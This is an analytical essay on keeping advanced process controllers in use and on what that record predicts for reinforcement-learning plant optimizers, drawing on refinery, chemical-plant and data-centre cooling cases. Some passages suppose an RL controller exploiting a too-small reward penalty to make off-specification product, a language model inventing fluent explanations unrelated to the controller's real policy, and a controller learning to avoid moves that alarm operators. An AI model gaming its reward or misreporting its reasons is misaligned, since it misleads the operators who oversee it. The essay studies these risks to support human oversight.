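Control engineers often have little time to look after APC controllers. In *Making APC Work*, Dhaliwal says the APC engineers he meets are also responsible for alarms, loop tuning and troubleshooting, and that APC takes up 15 to 20 percent of their workload. He is a consultant, so he has an interest in companies taking APC support more seriously. His figure amounts to six to eight hours of a 40-hour week. The typical engineer in Honeywell's older data looked after about six APC applications, which would leave little more than an hour a week for each, and tracing the cause of one unexplained feed cut can take longer than that.

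Chevron tried to avoid the decline that can follow when a controller's developer moves on. Cima told McMillan and Weiner that the company had built enough expertise to develop, maintain and improve its controllers without outside help.

Responsibility is also hard to assign because no one person can fix everything. In the case of the de-ethanizer's sticking steam valve, the operator notices the cycling, the control engineer can show that the valve is at fault, a technician has to repair it, and a manager decides whether that job comes before others. The 2008 Oil & Gas Journal article by two Matrikon employees divides duties along these lines. The control engineer works with the controller daily and deals with whatever operators report, and the shift supervisor watches for controllers that need too much attention. The article also recommends that the engineer regularly challenge the limits,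 which would catch forgotten clamps. Darby proposes that operations, planning and control staff review the limits together.

Dhaliwal puts the main responsibility on managers. He argues that they should give engineers objectives based on benefits as well as uptime, and that engineers should report to them regularly, perhaps every quarter. He also thinks planners and managers need basic training, so that their decisions fit what the controller is meant to do. Otherwise staff can come to repeat that "APC does not work", a belief he says is hard to change.

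Saudi Aramco has more than 100 MPCs at 20 facilities, according to Forbes and colleagues. A small central group reviews the models and the financial results, while engineers at each site check more often whether the controllers are on and whether their variables are stuck at limits. Site engineers can call the central group for help, an option that a single-site refinery may not have.

A company can instead try to reduce its need for experts. Isab, an Italian refiner, had used three APC technologies with varying results. *Revamping advanced process control* (Lodolo and Vedernikov, 2014) describes how the company standardized on Aspen Technology's software and spent two years replacing or rebuilding its old, low-performing controllers. One aim was to reduce the skills needed to develop and maintain them, partly by automating model upkeep. Cima would probably object, since he told interviewers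 that treating automation specialists as a commodity is counterproductive. But Isab's approach is understandable for a company that can't hire enough specialists. Even with automatic model upkeep, someone would still have to train the night shift and ask why a limit has changed.

### Sites that report better use

The case that best matches the advice comes from Total's refinery in Port Arthur, Texas. Conley and Diaz (2015), in *Refocus Your APC Program to Improve Profitability*, credit the refinery's high APC utilization to involving the people affected in designing, running and improving the controllers. Operations, technical, planning and maintenance staff received continuing training and regular reports. Conley and Diaz both worked at the refinery and said the approach would suit any vendor's software. They therefore had no product to promote, but they were judging their own program. Their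 published summary gives no utilization figure from before or after.

Forbes and colleagues compare sites at Saudi Aramco, where some of them worked. They report "clearly superior" use of MPC at facilities where operators attended basic training and communicated well with engineers. This is better evidence than a single success because the sites share a central support group. But they give no numbers, and a site that trains its operators may also have more engineers and repair its valves sooner.

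The cases with numbers don't show whether training kept controllers on. The Big West refinery used to keep the flash point of its diesel, the temperature at which its vapor can ignite, 5 to 10°F above the specification. PTQ reports that a new controller and a better estimate of the flash point cut the excess by about 4 to 5°F. This project was separate from the operator training, and the article doesn't include how long operators left either controller on. Yokogawa says the Deer Park coker controller earned almost three times the promised amount, but operator training was only one part of that project.

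The only randomized experiments cited here were on forecasting and involved no plants. Port Arthur's engineers credit involvement and training, while Lodolo and Vedernikov, one of whom worked for Aspen Technology, credit new technology. Both could be right, because a company reviving its controllers usually retunes them, repairs instruments, assigns staff and trains operators at about the same time.

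A plant could separate the effect of training from that of retuning with little extra work, because it already trains its crews at the panel one after another. Suppose each of four crews switches a controller off ten times a month. Engineers retune it in January and train two of the crews, leaving the other two until April. By March, the trained crews are switching it off four times a month and the untrained crews seven times. Retuning and anything else that affected all four crews would then account for a drop of three, and training for another three. An engineer who compared only the trained crews before and after January would attribute the whole drop of six to training.

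## What the record predicts for reinforcement-learning plant optimizers

Imubit used reinforcement learning (RL), not MPC, to build the controllers that Big West Oil turned into a training simulator. In RL, a program tries many actions, usually in a simulation, and learns which ones earn the highest numerical reward. Plants have used RL optimizers for only a few years, so nobody knows how many operators will still have them switched on in ten years. MPC's history is the best available guide, because an RL optimizer usually sits above the regulatory loops, as MPC does, and the same operator can switch it off.

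### How a learned controller chooses a move

Engineers call the learned rule a policy. It takes the plant's current readings and outputs setpoints or valve positions. The policy is often a neural network, a formula with thousands of numbers that training adjusts.

For the de-ethanizer, engineers could build a simulated column from the plant's past data and let the program run it hundreds of thousands of times. After each move the program would receive a reward, such as the hour's profit minus a penalty for exceeding a limit. At 0.8 percent ethane and a 20 kPa pressure drop, the trained program might raise feed by 30 t/h and steam by 1 t/h, the same move MPC calculated.

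An operator who wants to know why MPC stopped the feed increase at 30 can look at the table of gains, the prediction for each CV and the two active limits. A reinforcement-learning policy may have none of these. Buenemann, who works in marketing at Imubit, explains in *Answers to common questions about closed-loop AI control* that the company's controller doesn't solve anything while it runs, because it learned in training what to do across the range of conditions the unit may meet. Buenemann compares this to a child who has learned to walk and no longer calculates each step.

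A mistake in the reward is also harder to see than a mistake in a limit. Suppose engineers set the penalty at $400 an hour for each percentage point of ethane over the limit. From the best point, cutting steam by 1 t/h and adding 10 t/h of feed leaves the pressure drop unchanged and earns another $320 an hour, but raises the ethane by 0.6 points. The penalty is only $240 an hour, so the program learns to make off-specification product. A penalty above about $533 per point would prevent this. Takamitsu Matsubara is a professor at the Nara Institute of Science and Technology, which helped develop Yokogawa's algorithm. In an announcement by Yokogawa (2023), he calls reward design the key to reinforcement learning. Vendors can confine the controller's setpoints to a range that engineers choose, but this limits the feed and steam, not the ethane.

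Some RL controllers keep more of MPC's structure. Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022), in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, describe one that ran the chilled-water plants of large buildings. It repeated these steps every five minutes:

1. Generate up to 100,000 combinations of 12 settings, all of which obey 59 rules about permitted actions.
2. Use ten neural networks to predict, for each combination, the energy use and 24 limited readings over the next 15 minutes.
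3. Discard any combination likely to break a limit, with a wider margin where the ten networks disagree.
4. Choose the remaining combination with the lowest predicted energy use, after a similar allowance for disagreement.

A controller like this could show an operator which limit had ruled out an alternative. But in 5 percent of its decisions, or about 14 of the 288 it made each day, it tried an action that looked promising but uncertain, to learn from the result. An accurate explanation of one of those moves would be that the controller was collecting data, which an MPC does only during a plant test.

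### Where RL controllers have run

The most informative case in a chemical plant comes from ENEOS Materials in Yokkaichi, Japan, which makes butadiene, an ingredient of synthetic rubber. Yokogawa's FKDPP algorithm controls two valves on a distillation column there. Yokogawa reports that it ran for 35 consecutive days from January 17, 2022, and then for most of another year after a maintenance shutdown, before ENEOS Materials formally adopted it. The column used 40 percent less steam than under manual control. The trial did not compare FKDPP with MPC, because neither PID loops nor APC had been able to control these valves and operators had been moving them by hand.

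Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine* includes interviews with the plant's staff. One says that during the 35 days, he or she received several phone calls from operators asking whether they could stop the AI, because it operated the valves in ways they hadn't thought of. The same person says the operators are now comfortable with it. Another says that if something went wrong, they could stop the AI and return to normal operation, with the plant's safety equipment still in place.

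Yokogawa doesn't report what the callers were told or what share of the following year the controller was on. Since it describes the 35 days as continuous, they were presumably told to leave it running. The service factor for the trial was therefore close to 100 percent, but operators who telephone for permission are not freely choosing to use a controller. Once they were used to it, they also had a strong reason to keep it on, because switching it off meant going back to two valves that had given them a heavy workload.

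Yokogawa has since moved to a larger process, announcing that several FKDPP controllers were working together to run the acid gas removal unit at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia (Yokogawa, 2025). The unit removes the gases with a solvent called amine. *Aramco and Yokogawa commission multiple autonomous control AI agents* (Gas Processing News, 2025) reports early results of 10 to 15 percent less amine and steam use, about 5 percent less power use and a "significant decrease" in manual intervention, with a detailed evaluation still under way. Manual intervention is the right thing to measure, but neither that article nor the fuller account in Engineer Live, *Autonomous control has reached a new milestone at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant*, quantifies the decrease.

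Google's data centers are the best-known case outside the process industries. From 2016 an algorithm advised staff on how to run the cooling, and in 2018 Google let it act directly (Gamble and Gao, 2018, *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*). Staff could leave AI control at any time, and the local rules would take over. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) does not count this as confirmed RL because no public primary source establishes it. Luo and colleagues, most of whom worked for DeepMind or Google, describe their own RL algorithm as similar to the one in the data centers, but theirs predicts and searches much as MPC does, so caution about the label is understandable.

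Luo and colleagues report the best-controlled comparison. At a university and at a mixed-use commercial building, the RL controller and the existing rule-based one ran on alternate days for three months. The researchers compared only hours with similar weather and cooling demand, excluding the first two hours after each changeover. The RL controller used about 9 percent less energy at one site and 13 percent less at the other. Engineers had tuned the rule-based controller beforehand, which makes the savings more convincing. The researchers were testing their own product with Trane, a supplier of building controls, so the result isn't independent. Because the controllers alternated on a schedule, we can't tell from running time whether staff would have chosen to use the RL controller, and the paper doesn't report how often someone switched it off.

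In refining, Imubit claims by far the most installations. Imubit's *Customers and results* lists more than 100 controllers worldwide and over seven years of operation. The controllers include one on a catalytic cracking unit at the oil company MOL and one on a rotary kiln at Oxbow, which makes calcined petroleum coke. Most of the reported benefits come from Imubit or its customers, without the data needed to check them. One result is measured against APC, from a refinery that Imubit doesn't name, which recovered 2 to 3 percent more jet fuel after adding the RL controller on top of its APC. Like the old counts of MPCs, Imubit's total may include controllers that are switched off.

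The first RL controller at the Big West refinery raised the debutanizer column's throughput by 2 percent. PTQ reports that the refinery sustained "high application engagement" but gives no figure. PTQ (2025) claims that RL control of a catalytic cracker enables higher uptime, also without a figure. The only evidence from the cement industry is a testimonial in Imubit's *Powering the World's Most Complex Process Industries*, in which the producer Ash Grove praises the software's transparency.

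Companies have reported AI control at several other plants without saying how the controllers learned, so these cases are not yet evidence about RL. ENEOS's refinery at Kawasaki, a separate site from Yokkaichi, has a system built with the software company Preferred Networks. Preferred Networks' *ENEOS and PFN Succeed in Autonomous Operation of Petrochemical Plant* (2021) describes a trial in which the system ran a butadiene unit for two days. The system has run that unit continuously since January 2023. Indian Chemical News' *Eneos and PFN commences world's first AI-based autonomous operation* (2024) reports that a second system has adjusted 13 valves on a crude oil unit since January 2024. AltEnergyMag's *Borouge Advances Industry-First AI Autonomous Operations At Ruwais Facility* (2026) reports that Borouge and Honeywell completed a proof of concept at Ruwais in the United Arab Emirates,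 with potential efficiency gains of "up to 20%".

None of the companies appears to have published a service factor or a count of operator overrides. Their reports show that RL can control real equipment, sometimes for more than a year, but not whether operators use it more than they use MPC.

### Predictions and how to test them

Each common cause of MPC switch-offs leads to a prediction about RL:

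| Cause | Expected effect compared with MPC | What would refute the prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar moves | Stronger | Operators override correct RL moves no more often than correct MPC moves on similar units |
| Drift | Weaker for gradual change, stronger after a unit is rebuilt | RL accuracy declines as fast as MPC's between rebuilds, or RL returns to service as quickly after one |
| Missing constraints | Stronger | Engineers trace no more RL switch-offs to missing limits, and add the limits as quickly |
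| Faulty valves and instruments | Equal for valves, stronger for lost signals | Bad valves take RL out of service at a different rate, or RL stays on as often as MPC when an instrument fails |
| Upsets | Equal | Operators leave RL on through more equipment failures, without worse results |
| Lost support staff | Stronger once vendor support ends | A year after support ends, RL controllers are on as much as MPCs of the same age without support |

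The comparison has to match controllers by age, because MPC's problems often begin after the first year and most of these RL controllers are young. It also has to measure clamping. Imubit's *Operate and monitor AI in production* describes a screen on which operators can change the controller's constraints and move limits. By tightening these, they can leave an RL optimizer switched on but idle, as they do with MPC.

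A useful study would need only about 80 MPCs and 80 RL controllers. If 20 percent of the MPCs and 40 percent of the RL controllers were off at the same age, a study of that size would have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. Imubit alone claims enough installations to supply the RL sample, though controllers that share a site and its staff would provide less information than controllers at separate sites.

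### Moves that nobody expected

The cooling controller made some moves that would look wrong on a screen. At one point it gave a chiller a setpoint of 47°F when the water supply had an upper limit of 45°F. The chiller's sensor read 2°F higher than the one on the supply pipe, so a chiller set to 45 was producing water at 43. The controller had learned this offset from data. With a setpoint of 47, the supply came out at exactly 45.

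An MPC that cuts the feed for a distant reason is at least responding to a limit that somebody entered. No one had entered the sensor offset, so an operator who searched every limit and gain would not have found the reason for the 47, and might reasonably have switched the controller off.

The phone calls at Yokkaichi are early support for the prediction, because they came from operators who had only two valves to follow and an experienced team around them. The staff there now value the surprises, and one said people can gain know-how by watching moves that no human would think of. Learning this way may be easier with two valves and one level than with the dozens of variables on a cracking unit. Buenemann accepts that a strategy gets harder to explain as it becomes more complex.

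Engineers can still question a policy by changing one input and seeing how its output changes. If the steam cap is an input, they can check how the feed would change without it and get an answer as useful as the one MPC could provide. But how reliable the answer is depends on the training. Luo and colleagues found that their early networks predicted energy use well, but the predictions often didn't depend on the controller's actions. The old rule-based controller had hardly varied its settings, so the networks could predict energy use from the weather and demand alone. The team had to add tests of cause and effect, such as whether the prediction changed correctly when one chiller ran instead of two.

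Screens that show predictions can build operators' trust in a model without showing whether it has learned the effects of its moves. A board operator quoted in Imubit's *Deep Learning Process control* says that intuitive prediction plots mean always understanding which moves the unit will make. Such plots can help, but Luo's early networks would also have drawn accurate curves, and an operator would have had no way to see that they had learned nothing about the effect of a move.

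### Retraining and drift

The strongest argument for RL is that it can keep learning. Luo and colleagues retrained their networks every day, and the savings grew during one of the trials. They list more data, software fixes and cooler autumn weather as possible reasons. Imubit's staff watch each controller and propose retraining when they see a change in how the unit runs.

Suppose again that aging catalyst weakens one gain by 2 percent a month. After a year without retesting, an MPC's gain would be wrong by about a fifth, while a controller retrained every month on recent data would stay within about 2 percent. But if the networks learned equally from the whole year's data and had no reading that reflected the catalyst's age, they would learn an average gain and still overestimate the current one by about 13 percent.

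A policy can also handle changes that an MPC with a single linear model can't. If it has trained at both full and half rates, it can learn to make smaller steam corrections when the de-ethanizer slows down, where the MPC in the earlier example kept overcorrecting. PTQ's *Catalysis 2026 Issue* (2026) makes the same argument for catalytic crackers, whose yields are nonlinear. Engineers can partly solve this problem in MPC, for example by storing a model for each grade or feed, but they have to foresee the cases.

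A sudden change is harder for RL to handle. If a technician recalibrated the chiller's sensor, a 47°F setpoint would produce 47°F water, two degrees over the limit. Luo and colleagues saw a recalibration cause a large jump in readings. Their RL controller ran on alternate days, and they trained only on data from those days, so after three months a new day made up about 2 percent of the data. Daily retraining therefore doesn't guarantee that a controller adapts in a day, though the networks might have inferred the change from current readings.

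The shortage of data becomes serious after a plant rebuilds a unit. Buenemann says the time needed to collect enough data in the new conditions limits the speed of retraining. The reformer test at Saudi Aramco produced the data for new MPC models in about four days. An RL team could run such a test too, but would give up one of the method's selling points. If the operators run the unit by hand in the meantime and change little, they produce the kind of data from which Luo's networks learned to ignore actions.

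Yokogawa's 2023 announcement says that the same control model could remain in use at Yokkaichi after modifications during the shutdown, but the company's later interviews describe a new, more stable version that started in April 2022. Both can be true if the old model still worked and the company improved it anyway. In that case, most of the year-long run used an updated model, so it can't show how well the original would have lasted.

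### Limits that nobody wrote down

The people who ran the buildings in Luo's study could look at a situation and say whether it was acceptable, but they struggled to list every unacceptable situation in advance, which they had never had to do before. The team and Trane spent a long time on the list and still got some of the limits wrong. Some limits conflicted, so that no permitted action remained and the controller handed control back to the old rules. Others blocked actions that were routine under the old rules.

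MPC engineers have the same trouble, as with the de-ethanizer's fouled condenser, but they can correct it by adding the cooling-water valve as a CV and estimating a few gains. With a policy network, they may have to add the valve to the simulator, add a penalty to the reward and retrain the network. Past data may not help much. If operators have kept the valve below 90 percent open 99 percent of the time, a year of records contains only about 88 hours of operation at or above that level.

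Engineers can avoid some of this with a design like Luo's, which checks each action against written rules before taking it, so a new rule about actions takes effect at once. But the condenser problem calls for a limit on a reading, and the controller would need a new prediction of that reading to respect the limit.

### Bad valves, lost signals and upsets

A sticking valve should cause as much trouble for RL as for MPC, since both depend on it. A policy trained on years of data from that valve might learn to compensate for the sticking, as the cooling controller did for its sensor. That compensation becomes an error when a mechanic repairs the valve, as can happen with MPC.

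When an analyzer fails, MPC can drop the controlled variable it measures and keep running. A reinforcement-learning policy needs all its inputs, and engineers have to train it for each combination of missing signals they want it to handle. With 20 instruments, there are 20 ways to lose one and 190 ways to lose two. Imubit prepares its controllers for planned outages, but according to Buenemann, they switch themselves off during unplanned ones.

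A controller that shuts itself off when an analyzer fails will have a lower service factor, but it is sometimes the safer choice. The MPC raised the feed after the de-ethanizer's pump trip, and a controller that had shut itself off when the analyzer failed would not have. Operators might also trust such a controller more, since they would have less reason to fear it in an upset.

For upsets in general, the arguments for and against RL are roughly balanced. Engineers can train an RL program on thousands of simulated cooling failures, and those at Fadhili tested their controllers against a wide range of simulated disturbances. But somebody has to think of each failure and model it correctly. Hussein Zain, an Emerson vice president, notes in Asharq Al-Awsat's *كيف يضيّق الذكاء الاصطناعي فجوة التخطيط والتشغيل في مصافي النفط؟* that models built from data alone may fail in conditions missing from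 their training. He was speaking about refinery planning, and he sells models that combine data with physics, but the point applies equally to control. RL should have more of an advantage in routine changes than in equipment failures, because a change of crude oil appears many times in a refinery's records, while the last loss of cooling water may have been ten years ago.

### Who can repair the controller

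Buenemann says that Imubit's team does most of the retraining and has the site's staff review the result. The controller therefore still has somebody watching it if the plant's only control engineer leaves, unlike many MPCs.

The arrangement also makes the plant more dependent on its support contract. A plant that stops paying, or whose vendor closes, keeps a controller that few of its own people can change. An engineer with a textbook can correct one wrong gain in an MPC, but correcting a policy requires the simulator, the data and someone who knows how to train it. PTQ's article on Big West acknowledges that far fewer people understand deep neural networks than understand linear models. If a controller needs a change and nobody can make it, operators can only adjust its limits or switch it off.

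Yokkaichi had unusually good support. The plant's staff recalled that their counterparts at Yokogawa commented on the data every day, and the project won the company's President's Award. A tenth or hundredth installation is unlikely to get the same attention.

### Whether advice and explanations would help

Many companies begin by having the AI advise operators instead of controlling the plant directly. At Yokkaichi, operators typed the AI's suggested valve positions into the control system before the team connected the AI to it. In Singapore, the chemical company Evonik is testing Imubit's models this way, and GlobeNewswire's *Evonik and Imubit launch AI pilot in Singapore* (2026) reports that Evonik will decide on any further deployment after reviewing the results. Operators can ignore advice they disagree with, so an unfamiliar suggestion does no harm while they learn to judge it.

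A model's advice can be useful even if it never leads to automatic control. Operators at a plant in Evonik's C4 chemicals business use a dashboard of recommendations from a model that isn't based on RL. Chemical Processing's *Evonik Applies AI Models to Live C4 Plant Operations* reports that daily steam use fell by 6 percent on average after the dashboard was introduced in late 2024. Evonik's own researchers made the comparison, and other things may have changed at the same time.

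Following advice takes effort, however. MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018) reports that Google's advisory system saved around 40 percent of cooling energy. Google still automated it because carrying out the recommendations took "too much operator effort and supervision", as its staff explain in MediaPost's *Google Lets AI Run Data Cooling System For Search, Gmail, YouTube*. A controller that makes a suggestion every five minutes produces 144 in a 12-hour shift, which would take an operator 72 minutes at half a minute each.

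An advisory trial can also be misleading about how operators will treat the automatic version. Operators will tend to accept the suggestions they understand and skip the others, so the records would contain good results from familiar moves and very little about the moves most likely to make someone switch the controller off.

Language models might explain those moves to operators in ordinary words, but the products announced so far mostly serve other people. Processing Magazine's *Emerson advances industrial AI platform with new agentic capabilities* (2026) describes assistants for engineers who use simulation software and for refinery planners. An explanation for operators would have to come from rerunning the controller with a limit or reading changed. A language model given only the trends could write a fluent reason unrelated to the controller's policy, and an operator who believed it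 might leave a faulty controller on.

The most practical remedy so far is to start small. Big West began with the debutanizer, where the controller moved two MVs that operators already knew how to use, and tower operation improved within a day or two. An article in PTQ advises building the deepest trust with operations staff because they can turn the technology off. This is good advice for any controller. If RL projects also start small, their early results from simple columns will probably overstate how readily operators accept RL on a whole cracking unit.

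### When high use is a warning

If RL controllers have very high service factors, it could mean that operators have good reason to trust them or that they trust them too much. One member of the Yokkaichi staff put the current model's reliability at 100 percent, a figure that a trouble-free run can't support. Thirty-five days is 70 twelve-hour shifts, and 70 shifts without a bad move are still consistent with a chance as high as 4 percent of one per shift. Eleven months without one would lower that limit to about 0.5 percent, but only for the conditions that occurred in those months.

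Operators may also become less able to judge the controller as they come to trust it. The first crews at Yokkaichi knew from experience what the valves should do, which is why the AI's moves surprised them. An operator who joins in five years will have seen only the AI's moves, with nothing to compare them to. Rohe, in *Closed-loop AI and process control*, repeats a consulting firm's description of the operator's new role as "human on the loop", a supervisor of an AI that calculates and acts. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (2025) argues for distinguishing oversight from control, and notes loss of situational awareness among the criticisms of describing human control by levels of autonomy. The distinction matters here because an operator can monitor the AI and still be unable to run the unit after switching it off.

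A plant can check for overtrust on its simulator by giving crews some sound controllers and some with a hidden fault, such as a frozen analyzer. If a crew leaves both kinds on nine times out of ten, the high service factor comes from habit.

The cooling trials had a well-designed off switch. AI control began only when the building's operator turned it on. Either Trane or the research team could end it if uncomfortable with its recommendations, and it ended automatically after a serious limit violation or if the system found no permitted action. In every case, a person had to turn it back on. The old controller also ran every second day, so everyone knew the fallback worked.

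A process plant could copy part of this by running without its RL optimizer for one planned day a month. If the controller earns $2,400 a shift, a day of two shifts without it costs $4,800, or about 3 percent of the month's benefit. Operators would practice running the unit, engineers would learn whether the regulatory loops and any MPC underneath still work properly, and the plant would regularly measure what the optimizer is worth. The planned days should fall in steady conditions, and the service factor should exclude them so that nobody has a reason to skip them.

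Switch-offs also matter more for learned controllers because their faults are harder to find by inspection. An engineer reviewing an MPC can read its list of limits and notice that the condenser is missing. If a policy was trained with a penalty of $400 that should have been $600, its list of readings and limits will still look complete. The error may first show up when an operator sees the ethane over its limit and stops the controller.

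The controller can learn the wrong lesson from a switch-off, though. Suppose an RL controller takes an action that would raise the water temperature from 44°F to 48°F within 15 minutes, against a limit of 45°F. The operator switches it off after five minutes, at 45.5°F, and the old rules bring the temperature down. The data now include a peak of only 45.5°F, so retraining would make the networks greatly underestimate the action's harm. Deleting the episode would hide the danger completely. Treating every switch-off as a failure would teach the controller to avoid whatever alarms operators, including correct moves such as the 47°F setpoint. The training team therefore needs to know why the operator intervened, and operators are unlikely to answer truthfully if the plant punishes switch-offs.
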